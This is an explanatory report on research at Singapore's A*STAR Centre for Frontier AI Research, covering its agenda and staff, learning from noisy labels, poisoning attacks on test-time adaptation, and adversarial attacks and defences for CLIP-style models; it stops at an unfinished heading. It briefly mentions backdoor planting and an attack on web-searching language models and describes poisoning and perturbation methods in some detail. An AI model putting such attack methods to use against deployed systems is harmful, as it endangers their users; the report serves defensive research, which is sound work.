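# Trustworthy and responsible AI research at Singapore's A*STAR Centre for Frontier AI Research

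## The centre, its research agenda and the people who lead it

The Centre for Frontier AI Research (CFAR, pronounced "see-far") is a laboratory of the Agency for Science, Technology and Research (A*STAR), Singapore's lead public research agency. A*STAR set up CFAR in 2022 to do what it calls "use-inspired" basic research, meaning fundamental work on artificial intelligence that starts from practical problems. Ivor Tsang became the centre's director that January, and it officially opened on 7 December. Among other topics, its researchers study when people can rely on machine learning and how to make it more reliable.

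Many of CFAR's early investigators came from two older A*STAR institutes, the Institute for Infocomm Research (I²R) and the Institute of High Performance Computing, as A*STAR's *Our Team* shows. The agency has since merged the two into the Institute of Advanced Intelligence and Computing (IAIC), which began operating on 1 July 2026, according to A*STAR (2026). A*STAR now lists CFAR, with Tsang as research director, among IAIC's centres and programmes. IAIC also has a Safety & Security chapter under Marcus Tan and a separate centre for online safety.

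### The basic concepts

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. For example, a photo app can learn to find pictures of a user's aunt from earlier pictures tagged with her name. These tags are called labels, and **label noise** means that some of them are wrong. If the user tagged a few pictures of the aunt with her sister's name, the app may learn to confuse the two women.

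**Distribution shift** is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Suppose a car's camera software was trained on footage of dry, sunny roads and is then used in a tropical downpour. The software has not changed, but the lane markings no longer look the way they did in training.

An **adversarial example**, unlike the rain, is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. The change is often too slight for a person to notice. A few well-placed stickers on a stop sign, for example, might make the car's software read it as a speed limit sign, while a human driver would still recognise it as a stop sign.

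**Calibration** is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 of every 100 days for which she gave a 70 per cent chance of rain. A model that is right 80 per cent of the time but always reports 99 per cent confidence may be accurate enough to be useful, but its confidence figure doesn't help a doctor decide whether to order a second scan.

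An **explanation** is an account of why a model produced a particular output. For example, a bank's software might reject a loan application and list a short credit history as the main reason. This helps the applicant only if it was in fact the main reason, and checking that is harder than producing the explanation.

Researchers assess **group fairness** by comparing how a model treats different groups of people. If a hiring tool shortlists one in five men and one in ten women from equally qualified applicants, it treats the groups unequally. Researchers can measure this in several ways, and a model can pass one test and fail another.

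### From Resilient & Safe AI to Ethical and Trustworthy AI

When CFAR opened in 2022, A*STAR gave it three research areas: artificial general intelligence, Sustainable AI (which includes reducing the energy and computing power that models use) and Resilient & Safe AI. Reliability research fell under Resilient & Safe AI, which aimed to develop models that can recover from distribution shift. These models were intended for uses where errors can injure people, such as self-driving vehicles and automated diagnosis.

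The centre's earlier agenda for that area, in A*STAR's *Research Focus*, covered attacks and defences, robustness to data shifts, continual learning and explainable AI. The centre wanted models to adapt to changed data through continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its initial training. Explainable AI was meant to help engineers build better safeguards by showing them how a model reaches a prediction. Face recognition was an example of both bias and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model, usually by tampering with its training data.

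This arrangement lasted, with some additions, until the middle of 2026. In May the menu on the centre's website, which appears on A*STAR's *27 Papers Accepted at ICML 2026* (2026), still listed Resilient & Safe AI as one of five research pillars. By early September, staff titles referred to a new pillar, Ethical and Trustworthy AI (ETAI). A*STAR now lists four pillars: ETAI, Agentic Super Intelligence, AI for Transdisciplinary Science and Optimisation in AI.

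ETAI has a much wider remit than its predecessor. A*STAR's *Ethical and Trustworthy AI* divides it into five thrusts, and much of the old agenda now falls under the one on measurement. Researchers there build benchmarks and, where the problem allows it, formal bounds on what a model will do when someone attacks its inputs or when conditions shift from those in its training data. The same thrust covers privacy, including federated learning, with which several hospitals could train a shared model without pooling their records, and differential privacy, which adds measured randomness to training so that the finished model reveals very little about any one person. It also addresses who chooses between accuracy, robustness, fairness and privacy when they conflict.

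Research on explanation now falls under a thrust on how people work with AI. The researchers want decisions that people can understand and contest, and they hope to move beyond after-the-fact explanations to show how a model actually reasons. They run laboratory and field experiments with human participants to learn when a person should rely on a system and when to override it. They also ask how to keep years of working with AI from weakening the human judgement that oversight depends on.

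The remaining thrusts have no real counterpart in the older agenda. The first is about plural human values, a natural concern in a country with four official languages. A*STAR wants models that reason about values in context instead of imposing a single worldview. This means testing them across languages and cultures and finding ways to combine the preferences of people who disagree.

Another new line of research is on AI agents, systems that plan a task and carry it out by operating other software. An agent can make a wrong payment or delete the wrong file, as well as give a bad answer. The planned work includes automated red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its failures) and guardrails at every stage, from the agent's inputs and memory to its tool calls and outputs. It also includes controls over which actions an agent may take, which need approval and which ones people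 can undo afterwards.

The last addition is auditing and standards, which means turning principles into the checkable requirements that buyers, auditors and regulators would need. This is hardest when the auditor has no right to inspect a system's training data, internal parameters or update history.

The old agenda treated continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning, as a remedy for distribution shift. The new one also treats it as a problem for auditors, because a certificate issued in January may not describe the system running in June. But ETAI's agenda is still largely a set of questions, and most of CFAR's published work on trust predates the pillar.

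### Who leads the work

Tsang's own research belongs to the older part of the agenda. He works on transfer learning, which applies what a model learned on one task or data set to another, and on learning from weak or faulty labels. According to A*STAR's *Prof Ivor Tsang*, his work on noisy labels won a Most Influential Paper award for NeurIPS 2018, one of the field's main conferences. Since 2024 he has also led a national initiative on trustworthy foundation models, the large general-purpose models that chatbots and many other systems run on.

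Ong Yew Soon, A*STAR's chief AI scientist, advises the centre and has co-authored papers across its pillars. Several of his papers on trust are about models that signal when they are unsure. One, listed in A*STAR's *28 Papers Accepted at ICML 2026* (2026), estimates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a model's lack of knowledge and could be reduced with more data. Another, listed in A*STAR's *17 Papers Accepted at ICLR 2026*, gets reasoning models to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing.

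Joey Zhou, who works on attacks, deepfakes and privacy, has been CFAR's deputy director since 2024. His CV (Zhou, 2026, *Joey Tianyi Zhou*) lists a 2020 paper on fooling text classifiers, which has about 1,800 citations, and two current grants of roughly S$1 million each. One grant is for tracing deepfakes to the models that made them, and the other is for sharing data without exposing private information. In 2026 he also became a tenured associate professor at Singapore Management University and took charge of IAIC's chapter on AI agents.

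Nancy Chen is the group lead for ETAI. According to A*STAR's *Nancy F. Chen*, she also heads a group on multimodal generative AI and a programme on AI for education. She works on multilingual speech and language technology, which closely fits the new thrust on plural values. Her papers in A*STAR's *12 Papers Accepted at EMNLP 2026* (2026) include a test of how well language models understand regional varieties of Chinese and a simulator for culturally informed assistance in ten East and Southeast Asian regions.

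Liu Zhengyuan leads the Ethical AI team within the pillar. On his site, *Zhengyuan Liu*, he lists his interests as the accessibility, reliability and explainability of human-centred AI. He and Chen co-wrote, with others, a study of hiring bias in Singapore in which language models inferred applicants' demographics from details in anonymised résumés that were irrelevant to the job. Li Jing, a CFAR scientist in trustworthy machine learning, also studies fairness.

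Atsushi Nitanda, a principal scientist at CFAR with a joint post at Nanyang Technological University, works on mathematical theory, mostly on why the procedures that train models succeed. He and Futoshi Futami had a paper at ICLR 2026 on how far a model's good calibration on its training data carries over to new data.

Zhang Jie, a scientist and the centre's innovation lead, is now the central figure in its security research. His slides for an August 2025 talk, *Advancing Trustworthy and Responsible AI* (Zhang, 2025), still use the name Resilient & Safe AI. They cover both digital and physical attacks, including misleading text placed in a scene and spoofed GPS signals. They also describe a platform for testing self-driving vehicles, organised by Singapore's Ministry of Defence. The platform includes at least 19 attacks and 13 defences. In one physical test, a fake person makes a car slow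 down or brake on a bridge. Beyond security, the slides present GenderCARE, a framework for measuring and reducing gender bias in language models.

Xu Xun, a senior scientist, specialises in test-time adaptation, which updates a trained model on the unlabelled data it meets in use. This may help a model handle distribution shift, but an attacker who supplies the data can influence the update. Xu, Foo Chuan Sheng and others examined this danger in a paper at ICLR 2025, listed on ML Anthology's *Su, Yongyi* page. Xu's website listed him at I²R before the merger, and CFAR's September 2026 announcement lists him among its scientists.

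Foo has left the centre. He was a CFAR investigator who also helped to run a department at I²R, and he studied models that withstand data shifts. Guo Qing joined CFAR in 2022 as a senior research scientist and principal investigator, and is now a full professor at Nankai University in China, according to *About me* on his website. He led much of the centre's work on adversarial attacks. His old team list includes Zhang, and the two still publish together. Posts at CFAR change quickly. Pan Yuangang is listed as a senior scientist for ICLR 2026 but as a former researcher in the EMNLP list, which the centre posted that September.

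### What counts as a CFAR paper

CFAR announces its papers separately for each conference. Each announcement names the centre's own scientists first, then lists every paper with all its authors, using asterisks to mark people with other ties to CFAR. In the list for EMNLP 2026, a conference on language technology, one asterisk means a former CFAR student, two a former researcher, three a current student and four a current postdoctoral or visiting scientist. An author with no asterisk may be on the staff or have no tie to CFAR, and readers can tell which only by checking the names at the top.

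A "CFAR paper" is therefore any paper that CFAR lists as its own, even if few of its authors have ties to the centre. WaterDrum, a method for measuring whether a language model has really forgotten data it was told to remove, has ten authors. The ICLR 2026 list marks only two of them, one as a current student and Foo as a former researcher. None of the scientists named at the top of the announcement is among the ten. An ICML 2026 paper on attacking language models that search the web has eight authors, of whom only Zhang is on CFAR's staff list. Crediting results like these to the centre alone would be a mistake.

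The paper totals need similar care because they cover all of the centre's subjects. CFAR lists 28 papers at ICML 2026 and 17 at ICLR 2026, both general machine-learning conferences, and A*STAR's *News* gives 11 for NeurIPS 2026, down from 14 the year before. Of the 28 ICML papers, about six deal directly with attacks, unsafe behaviour or uncertainty. The others cover faster text generation, the compression of training data, robot navigation and many other subjects.

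CFAR first announced 27 papers for ICML and 16 for ICLR. Later versions of the lists add Chen, who has one paper in each. Zhou lists another ICML 2026 paper, on planting backdoors in models that handle both images and text, which is missing from the centre's 28.

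## Learning from wrong labels and adapting to changed data

Tsang's research on wrong labels began years before CFAR opened. It deals with the capacity of deep networks to memorise all their training data, including the errors. If someone labels some of the dogs in a set of animal photos "cat", a large network trained on the set can eventually reproduce every one of those errors by using details of the individual pictures. It then does worse on new photos.

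Networks tend to learn simple patterns first, though. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) found this by comparing training on real data with training on noise. Most correct labels follow such patterns, because most images of cats share visible features. A dog mislabelled as a cat is an exception, which the network can fit only by memorising it. For a while, then, the network gives the wrong label a low probability. This makes the example stand out by its high loss, the penalty that training is designed to reduce.

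### Co-teaching

Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, turned this head start into a filter. Tsang was one of the authors, as was Xingrui Yu, now a CFAR scientist, but both were then at the University of Technology Sydney. The method trains two networks side by side on the same data, in small batches. For each batch:

1. Both networks compute their loss on every example.
2. Each network keeps the examples on which its own loss is smallest and sets the rest aside.
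3. The networks swap selections, so that each one updates its weights on the examples the other kept.

The share of a batch that each network keeps depends on the epoch T, meaning the number of passes through the data so far:

R(T) = 1 − min(τT/T_k, τ)

Here τ is the final share of examples to drop, normally set to the proportion of wrong labels, and T_k is the epoch at which dropping reaches that share. For a batch of 128 with τ = 0.5 and T_k = 10, the formula gives 1 − 0.25 at epoch 5, so each network keeps 96 examples. From epoch 10 onwards, each keeps 64. Using nearly all the data at the start does little harm because the networks have not yet begun to memorise. If they continued to use nearly all of it, they would start to fit the wrong labels, whose losses would shrink until the filter could no longer detect them.

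The two networks swap selections because a network that picks its own training data also trains on its own mistakes and grows more confident in them. Networks with different random starting weights make somewhat different mistakes, so each may correct errors the other let through. Han and colleagues compare this to students checking each other's exam papers. They support this intuition with experiments and leave a theoretical guarantee to later work.

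For those experiments they took three clean image collections and corrupted the labels themselves. In symmetric noise, a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. In pair noise, all the errors for one class go to a single other class, as when annotators confuse two similar breeds of dog. Pair noise at 45 per cent is the hardest case, since the true label outnumbers one particular rival by only 55 to 45. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos in ten classes:

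| Wrong labels in training | Ordinary training | Noise-matrix correction | MentorNet (one network selects its own data) | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, symmetric | 76.3% | 84.6% | 80.8% | 82.3% |
| 50%, symmetric | 48.9% | 59.8% | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| 45%, pair | 49.5% | 6.6% | 58.1% | 72.6% |

With 100 classes instead of ten, the advantage over ordinary training in the hardest case shrank to 2.8 percentage points (34.8 against 32.0 per cent).

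These figures are out of date. They come from nine-layer networks, and later methods use the examples that Co-teaching discards. DivideMix, which Junnan Li, Richard Socher and Steven Hoi published in 2020, also trains two networks, but it removes the suspect labels and keeps training on the images. With a larger network, it exceeded 90 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with half the labels flipped.

The results also depended on knowing the true noise rate, which Han and colleagues used as τ but real users rarely know. They suggest estimating it from validation data when it is unknown. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they tried other values under 45 per cent pair noise. Dropping examples at half the true rate gave 66.7 per cent accuracy, the true rate gave 87.6, 1.25 times the true rate gave 97.9 and 1.5 times gave 69.5. Dropping slightly more than the true rate probably removed errors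 that had slipped through the filter, and MNIST has plenty of easy digits to spare. But someone without clean data to test on can't find the best setting, and accuracy was much lower at the settings on either side of it.

Another weakness remains at any value of τ, because a small loss means that an example is easy, not necessarily that its label is correct. A correct label on an unusual case, such as a rare disease in a set of scans, can look just like an error. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) cites evidence that high accuracy on new data requires some memorisation, so a filter that prevents memorisation may reduce accuracy most on these rare cases.

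### Modelling the noise instead

The alternative is to keep every example and describe how the labels went wrong. The usual way is with a noise matrix, a table that gives the probability of each recorded label for each true class. Suppose annotators label 20 per cent of cats "dog" and 10 per cent of dogs "cat". If the network gives a photo a 90 per cent chance of showing a cat, the chance that its recorded label is "cat" should be 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 73 per cent. Training compares this adjusted figure with the recorded label. A "dog" label on the photo then changes the network less, because the matrix already allows for some cats being labelled "dog".

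Jiangchao Yao, Tsang and others built a version of this in *Safeguarded Dynamic Label Regression for Generalized Noisy Supervision* (2019) and a 2023 journal paper, *Latent Class-Conditional Noise Model*. They treat the true label as a hidden variable. The network predicts a true label for each example, and the matching row of the matrix gives the probability of each recorded label. They also treat the matrix as uncertain and give each row a Dirichlet prior, a probability distribution over sets of proportions that add up to one. This keeps a few unusual examples from changing the estimate too much.

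The matrix is the weak point of this approach. In Han and colleagues' tests, a simpler method that estimated it from an ordinary network beat Co-teaching on all three image sets when 20 per cent of labels were wrong. The simpler method had the advantage of using all the data. With 45 per cent pair noise, however, it failed, scoring 0.24 per cent on MNIST, where random guessing scores about 10 per cent. A score that far below chance suggests it had learned to swap the classes systematically. The Bayesian treatment was a response to similarly fragile results in earlier noise models. The matrix's size is also a problem, since 100 classes require 10,000 entries.

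Even a perfect estimate would rest on the strong assumption that the recorded label depends on the true class and nothing else about the input. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) states this assumption formally. Real annotators don't behave like that. A radiologist misses faint tumours more often than obvious ones, but a single error rate for "tumour" averages over the two.

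Researchers have since applied the idea of a hidden true label to training language models. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (ICML 2026) estimates how reliable each annotator is and infers the true preferences behind the annotators' conflicting judgements.

### When a language model writes the labels

Language models now write many labels. They do this cheaply and quickly, but their errors are not random flips like those in the 2018 benchmarks. *Verification and Co-Alignment via Heterogeneous Consistency for Preference-Aligned LLM Annotations* (Chen, Yin and Tsang, 2026) addresses the case where someone needs thousands of short texts sorted into categories but has hand-labelled only about 5 per cent as many. All three authors list the centre as an affiliation.

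Their method compares a language model's labels with those of a much smaller model, MiniLM, which has about 23 million parameters. MiniLM turns each text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts are close together, and gives a new text the category whose hand-labelled examples are nearest. The language model labels the same text twice, once unaided and once with MiniLM's answer in its prompt. If all three labels match, the text counts as consistent.

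Chen and colleagues define the CAI ratio as the number of consistent texts divided by the number of inconsistent ones, so 800 consistent and 200 inconsistent texts give a ratio of 4. The method then relabels each inconsistent text by a majority vote among its nearest neighbours in the trusted set. Texts whose new label matches the language model's original label join that set, and the rest go through a second vote.

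Chen and colleagues tested this on eight public datasets with between 18 and 150 categories, including banking questions, commands to voice assistants and forum posts. The most striking gains were for Llama 3 8B, a small open model. Its accuracy on CLINC, a set of user requests, rose from 32.5 to 82.4 per cent. But MiniLM and the hand-labelled examples reached 79.0 per cent on CLINC without a language model. Across the eight datasets, the full method beat MiniLM alone by 2.6 to 10.9 percentage points, a real improvement but much smaller than Llama's gain on CLINC.

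With GPT-4o mini, a stronger labeller, the correction did harm on three of the eight datasets:

| Dataset | MiniLM alone | GPT-4o mini alone | After correction | CAI ratio, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTOP Intent | 52.5% | 75.0% | 67.1% | 0.74 → 1.66 |
| StackExchange | 32.3% | 51.9% | 45.2% | 0.31 → 0.66 |
| Massive Intent | 61.8% | 76.9% | 72.5% | 1.47 → 3.30 |

In each case GPT-4o mini started at least 15 points ahead of MiniLM, and on the other five datasets it was never more than six ahead. The vote seems to have made GPT-4o mini's labels more like MiniLM's, which were worse. Agreement still rose, which is unsurprising because the vote relies on the same kind of text similarity as MiniLM. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the first two failures and suggest that a rise to well above 1 usually comes with better labels, but Massive Intent is a counterexample in their own results.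 The problem is likely to grow because current language models are far stronger than any of the three in the study.

The ratio looks more useful for flagging low accuracy before any correction. Its correlation with accuracy across datasets ranged from 0.72 to 0.93, depending on the language model. Using it to choose between models is harder. In a precursor to this work, *Evaluating LLMs without Oracle Feedback* (2025), Chen, Yin and Tsang report that the ratio picked the most accurate of four language models on six of ten datasets. It picked Gemini 1.5 Flash all ten times, so always using Gemini would have done just as well.

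Models can also agree because they make the same mistakes. In *TaP* (2025), a study of machine-written preference labels, language models agreed with one another more than 90 per cent of the time but with people only around 80 per cent in many comparisons. Pairing a language model with a very different kind of model, as Chen and colleagues do, should reduce this risk, but a high ratio doesn't rule out shared mistakes.

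A related paper by Yu, Tsang and others, on A*STAR's list for ICLR 2026, deals with faulty reference models in Direct Preference Optimisation. This method trains a language model on pairs of better and worse answers, using a frozen reference model as its baseline. If the reference model wrongly favours the worse answer, training can stop too early. The paper proposes HyPO, which changes one line of the method to ignore the reference model in such cases.

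### Adapting a model while it is in use

Perfect labels don't help much if the data changes after training. Test-time adaptation tries to correct for such changes by updating the model as it processes batches of new images. These images have no labels, so the method computes a substitute for the usual loss from the model's predictions. A common choice is entropy, which is high when a prediction is spread over many classes and low when one class dominates. The method then adjusts some of the model's weights to lower the entropy and uses the updated model on the next batch. Many methods also use each batch to re-estimate the average and spread of the model's internal signals, which a change in lighting or image quality can shift.

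Adaptation can improve accuracy substantially. On ImageNet-C, a collection of artificially corrupted photos, one standard network classifies 17.9 per cent of images correctly without adaptation and 46.6 per cent with a recent method called ROID. But the model learns from its own guesses, which can reduce accuracy even without an attack. On CIFAR-100-C, a simple entropy method called TENT cut accuracy from 53.8 to 39.8 per cent.

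An attacker can do further damage by sending in poisoned images. These change the model itself and so harm other users whose own images are unaltered, whereas an adversarial example fools a fixed model about one input. Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* that earlier studies overstated the danger by assuming too powerful an attacker. One study gave the attacker access to the model's current weights and other users' images, and another let the attacker inject all the poisoned images before adaptation began.

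Su and colleagues studied a more realistic setting, in which the attacker knows only the model's design and original weights, sees only the answers to its own queries, and has to share the stream of incoming images with ordinary users. They designed stronger attacks to fit these limits. The attacker uses the answers it receives to keep an approximate copy of the changing model. It then slightly alters its own images so that they still resemble normal data to the model but push the updates in a harmful direction. Attacks using the copy worked about as well as attacks with access to the live model, so keeping the updated weights secret offers little protection.

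The table gives accuracy on other users' images, first without poison and then under the more damaging of the two new attacks, with poisoned batches spread evenly through the stream:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 56.2% | 53.8% | 17.9% |
| TENT | 80.3% → 26.1% | 39.8% → 7.9% | 36.5% → 22.0% |
| SAR | 81.1% → 73.2% | 68.4% → 43.9% | 38.7% → 27.4% |
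| CoTTA | 83.5% → 81.9% | 67.9% → 67.2% | 37.0% → 33.6% |
| ROID | 83.6% → 80.9% | 70.9% → 67.7% | 46.6% → 42.3% |

Su and colleagues conclude that adaptation is more robust than people had believed, but its robustness depends heavily on the method. CoTTA and ROID support their conclusion, since they lost less than five points in every case. The results for TENT are hard to reconcile with it. A poisoned TENT still did better than no adaptation on ImageNet-C, but it ended up 30 points worse on CIFAR-10-C.

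The more robust methods also suggested defences. Su and colleagues added safeguards one at a time to plain entropy minimisation and measured accuracy on CIFAR-10-C under both attacks, one that makes the model's predictions on the poisoned images uncertain and one that makes them confidently wrong.

- With no safeguard, accuracy was 26.1 per cent under the first attack and 45.9 under the second.
- Skipping updates on uncertain images raised these to 64.1 and 53.8 per cent. The threshold was strict, and an image had to get a confidence of roughly 98 per cent to count.
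- Also requiring consistent predictions on altered copies of each image brought them to 80.0 and 76.0 per cent.
- Adding a slow-moving average of the model's weights, so that no single batch could change it much, gave 80.2 and 79.8 per cent.

That is almost the 80.3 per cent that the undefended method reached with no poison. Randomly resetting some weights to their original values helped when used alone but added nothing to the other three safeguards. The safeguards were added in only one order, so the figures don't show how much each would do by itself. An attacker who planned for all the safeguards might also do more damage.

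A*STAR CFAR's *18 Papers Accepted at ICLR 2025* (2025) lists this study, although the study's A*STAR authors, including Xu, gave I²R as their address. The centre's more recent work on changing data addresses other problems. None of the 14 papers that A*STAR CFAR lists for NeurIPS 2025 is about test-time adaptation or label noise. At ICLR 2026, Feng Zeyu, Yin and others presented a way to transfer learned skills to an environment that responds differently to the same actions. An ICML 2026 paper by Yu, Tsang and others, on A*STAR's list for that conference, is about models that must learn new classes in stages. Its method combines features adapted to the new task with frozen ones from a pretrained model, and uses the link between images and text to correct biased predictions.

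## Withstanding deliberate attack

Poisoned images damage a model that keeps learning after release. Much of CFAR's other work on attacks is about models with fixed weights, where the attacker can only alter the inputs. To defend these models, researchers usually state what the attacker may change, harden the model against such changes, and measure its accuracy on unaltered inputs (clean accuracy) and under the stated attack (robust accuracy).

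For images, researchers usually set a limit, ε, on how much an attacker may change any pixel. A pixel's red, green and blue values each run from 0 to 255, so an ε of 1/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by a single step, which nobody would notice. Researchers also have to state what the attacker knows. In a white-box test, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate which changes would do the most damage. In other tests, the attacker can only submit images and see the model's answers. Confidence scores make the attacker's search easier, but some attacks don't need them. One of the papers that A*STAR lists for ICML 2026, by Feiyang Wang, Tsang and others, improves an attack that needs only the final label.

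### Adversarial training and its costs

The standard way to harden a model is adversarial training, which attacks the model during training and teaches it to give the right answer anyway. In symbols, the aim is:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a training image, y is its correct label, and δ is the attacker's change, with size ‖δ‖ at most ε. The model is f_θ, with weights θ, and L is the loss. The inner part of the formula finds the change that most increases the current model's loss. E is the average over the training data, and the outer part adjusts the weights to minimize the average worst-case loss.

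Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a large network. Researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any pixel that has exceeded the budget, and repeats. Each repetition needs a pass through the network and back. With three repetitions, each update to the weights takes four passes instead of one, so training needs about four times as much computation.

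Hardening often lowers clean accuracy too. The model has to give the same answer for every image within the budget, so it can't rely on faint details that an attacker could change, even if those details would help it tell two breeds of dog apart. A larger budget rules out more of these details.

Adversarial training can do more harm to vision-language models than to ordinary image classifiers. CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, turns both images and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. To classify a photo, it compares the photo's embedding with those of captions such as "This is a photo of a cat" and picks the closest. A user can therefore add a category by writing a caption, without retraining the model. This is called zero-shot classification, and it works only while images and captions stay matched across a huge range of subjects. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025) explains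 that ordinary adversarial training breaks that match. TeCoA, a method from 2023, reduced the damage by training the model to keep an attacked image's embedding close to that of the right caption and away from those of the wrong ones. CFAR's researchers use TeCoA as a baseline.

### Fine-tuning against attack

Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model a little further, is the most common way to harden CLIP. Dong, Koniusz and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models by Closed-form Alignment* that the usual method discards useful information. PGD builds an attack in steps, but fine-tuning normally uses only the final image. The intermediate images, and others near them, show in more detail where the model's answer starts to change.

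Their method forms a triangle, a simple kind of simplex, from the clean image and two consecutive points on the attack's path. It then trains the model to make the same prediction throughout the triangle as for the clean image. Drawing enough sample images from all these triangles would be very slow, so Dong and colleagues use a Taylor expansion, which estimates a function's values near the clean image from its slope and curvature there. This approximation lets them derive an upper bound on the mismatch over a whole triangle, as if they had drawn infinitely many samples. It becomes less reliable further from the clean image, so the method may work best for small perturbations. Dong and colleagues report state-of-the-art robustness across 15 datasets.

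Junhao Dong, whom A*STAR CFAR listed as a student in 2025, has written a series of papers on this problem with Ong and Piotr Koniusz. In one of them, *Robustifying Zero-Shot Vision Language Models by Subspaces Alignment* (2025), Dong, Koniusz and colleagues match whole groups of altered images and reworded captions instead of single pairs.

In a later paper, *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that models trained to withstand attacks on specific classes, such as horses and zebras, do poorly against attacks on broader ones, such as "equine". They therefore train models on attacks that target several levels of the class tree at once. The method also places the embeddings in hyperbolic space, a curved space that suits branching trees, with general classes near the centre and specific ones near the edge. Adding the broader classes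 in ordinary space raised robust accuracy on specific classes only from 37.6 to 38.2 per cent, while the full method raised it to 42.7 per cent.

They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photos, using three-step attacks. They then tested it on ImageNet and 14 other datasets, which include pets, food, satellite images and tissue samples. The table gives average accuracy, with a 20-step PGD attack at a budget of 1/255:

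| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without hardening | 64.9% | 7.2% |
| TeCoA (2023) | 52.6% | 38.9% |
| FARE (2024) | 59.7% | 37.9% |
| Subspace alignment (2025) | 61.7% | 43.9% |
| Hierarchical method | 62.1% | 44.3% |
| Hierarchical method, five class trees | 62.5% | 45.4% |

At this budget, hardening now lowers clean accuracy by only two or three points. The hierarchical method performs only slightly better than subspace alignment, but subspace alignment needs ten times as many image variations and 50 times as many text variations. The main comparisons leave out the path-simplex method, so they don't show whether it is better than the hierarchical method. Attacking all levels of the tree with a single change added only three minutes to a 70-minute pass through the training data, whereas a separate attack for each level more than doubled the time.

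The downside grows quickly as the budget increases. In the next table, Dong and colleagues used the same budget for training and testing. AutoAttack combines several different attacks, and researchers use it as a stricter check than PGD alone.

| Budget | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 62.1% | 44.3% | 42.7% |
| 2/255 | 52.3% | 31.6% | 29.5% |
| 3/255 | 44.3% | 24.6% | 20.0% |
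| 4/255 | 38.8% | 19.0% | 14.7% |

A change of four steps in 255 is still slight. Hardening the model against it lowered clean accuracy by 26 points compared with unhardened CLIP, and the model still got about 85 per cent of the attacked images wrong. Training against smaller changes doesn't solve this, because the model hardened at 1/255 scored 9.9 per cent under PGD at 4/255. The type of change also matters, as attacks on the text and image together cut that model's accuracy to about 31 per cent.

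The trade-off remains. In October 2026, *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* still called it a central challenge to preserve the match between images and text while hardening a model against attack.

### Learning robustness from a weaker model

Fine-tuning of this kind also needs correct labels, which people may not be able to supply for the most capable models. One response is weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model's outputs guide the training of a stronger one. Researchers hope the stronger model will use this imperfect guidance to draw on what it has already learned and outperform the weaker model.

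Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust SuperAlignment* that resistance to attack usually doesn't carry over from a teacher model to the strong model it trains. The strong model learns how its teacher handles ordinary images, but this training normally includes no adversarial examples. The paper's method is meant to transfer robustness as well, without human labels.

The weak model makes mistakes, so its guidance, like the noisy labels in the previous section, is sometimes wrong. Dong and colleagues therefore re-weight the guidance, so that some of it counts for more than the rest, and refine it before the strong model learns from it. They also analyse the conditions under which robustness can transfer. They report that the method works on various vision-language benchmarks and can be added to large models. If so, a developer with a small, well-defended model could use it to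 help defend a larger one.

### Repairing images in use

A third option leaves the model alone and tries to undo the attack when an image arrives. *Self-Calibrated Consistency*, an ICML 2026 paper by the CFAR scientist Du Jiawei and others, builds on an earlier defence known as test-time counterattack. That defence uses an odd property of attacked images, which is that their embeddings can seem unusually stable when the image changes slightly. It alters the image again to push the embedding away from where the attacker left it. This often helps, but Liu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Calibrated Consistency can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models*, found that the embedding can end up next to another wrong caption. Their method gives the push a direction:

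1. A short counterattack moves the image away from its attacked state.
2. CLIP classifies slightly different copies of the result, some mirrored and all with a little random noise. The average of its predictions serves as a provisional answer.
3. The method goes back to the image it received and alters it to bring its embedding closer to the provisional answer and further from the nearest rival caption.
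4. CLIP classifies two copies of the repaired image, and the average gives the final answer.

The method needs no labels or retraining. In one test it took 0.0125 seconds per image, compared with 0.37 seconds for a rival defence that makes 64 copies. It also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so one user's images can't poison the model for everyone else, which can happen with test-time adaptation.

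Liu and colleagues tested the method on 16 general datasets and six medical ones. On the general datasets they used two attacks, ten-step PGD and the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which pursues a different objective. These are the averages:

| Defence | Clean | PGD, 1/255 | CW, 1/255 | PGD, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| Test-time counterattack | 59.8% | 39.2% | 38.2% | 20.6% |
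| Self-Calibrated Consistency | 60.2% | 51.7% | 49.4% | 27.9% |

The six medical datasets included breast ultrasound, knee X-rays and chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients. BioMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on biomedical material, averaged 44.9 per cent accuracy on clean images from these datasets and almost zero under a 1/255 attack. The defence raised accuracy under attack to 34.0 per cent and left clean accuracy nearly unchanged.

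The centre has worked on a similar idea for models that answer questions about images. According to A*STAR's *16 Papers Accepted at ICML 2025* (2025), a defence by Guo and others, which also needs no training, uses the model's reading of part of an image to adjust its response when the full image appears to be under attack.

### Why a defence can look better than it is

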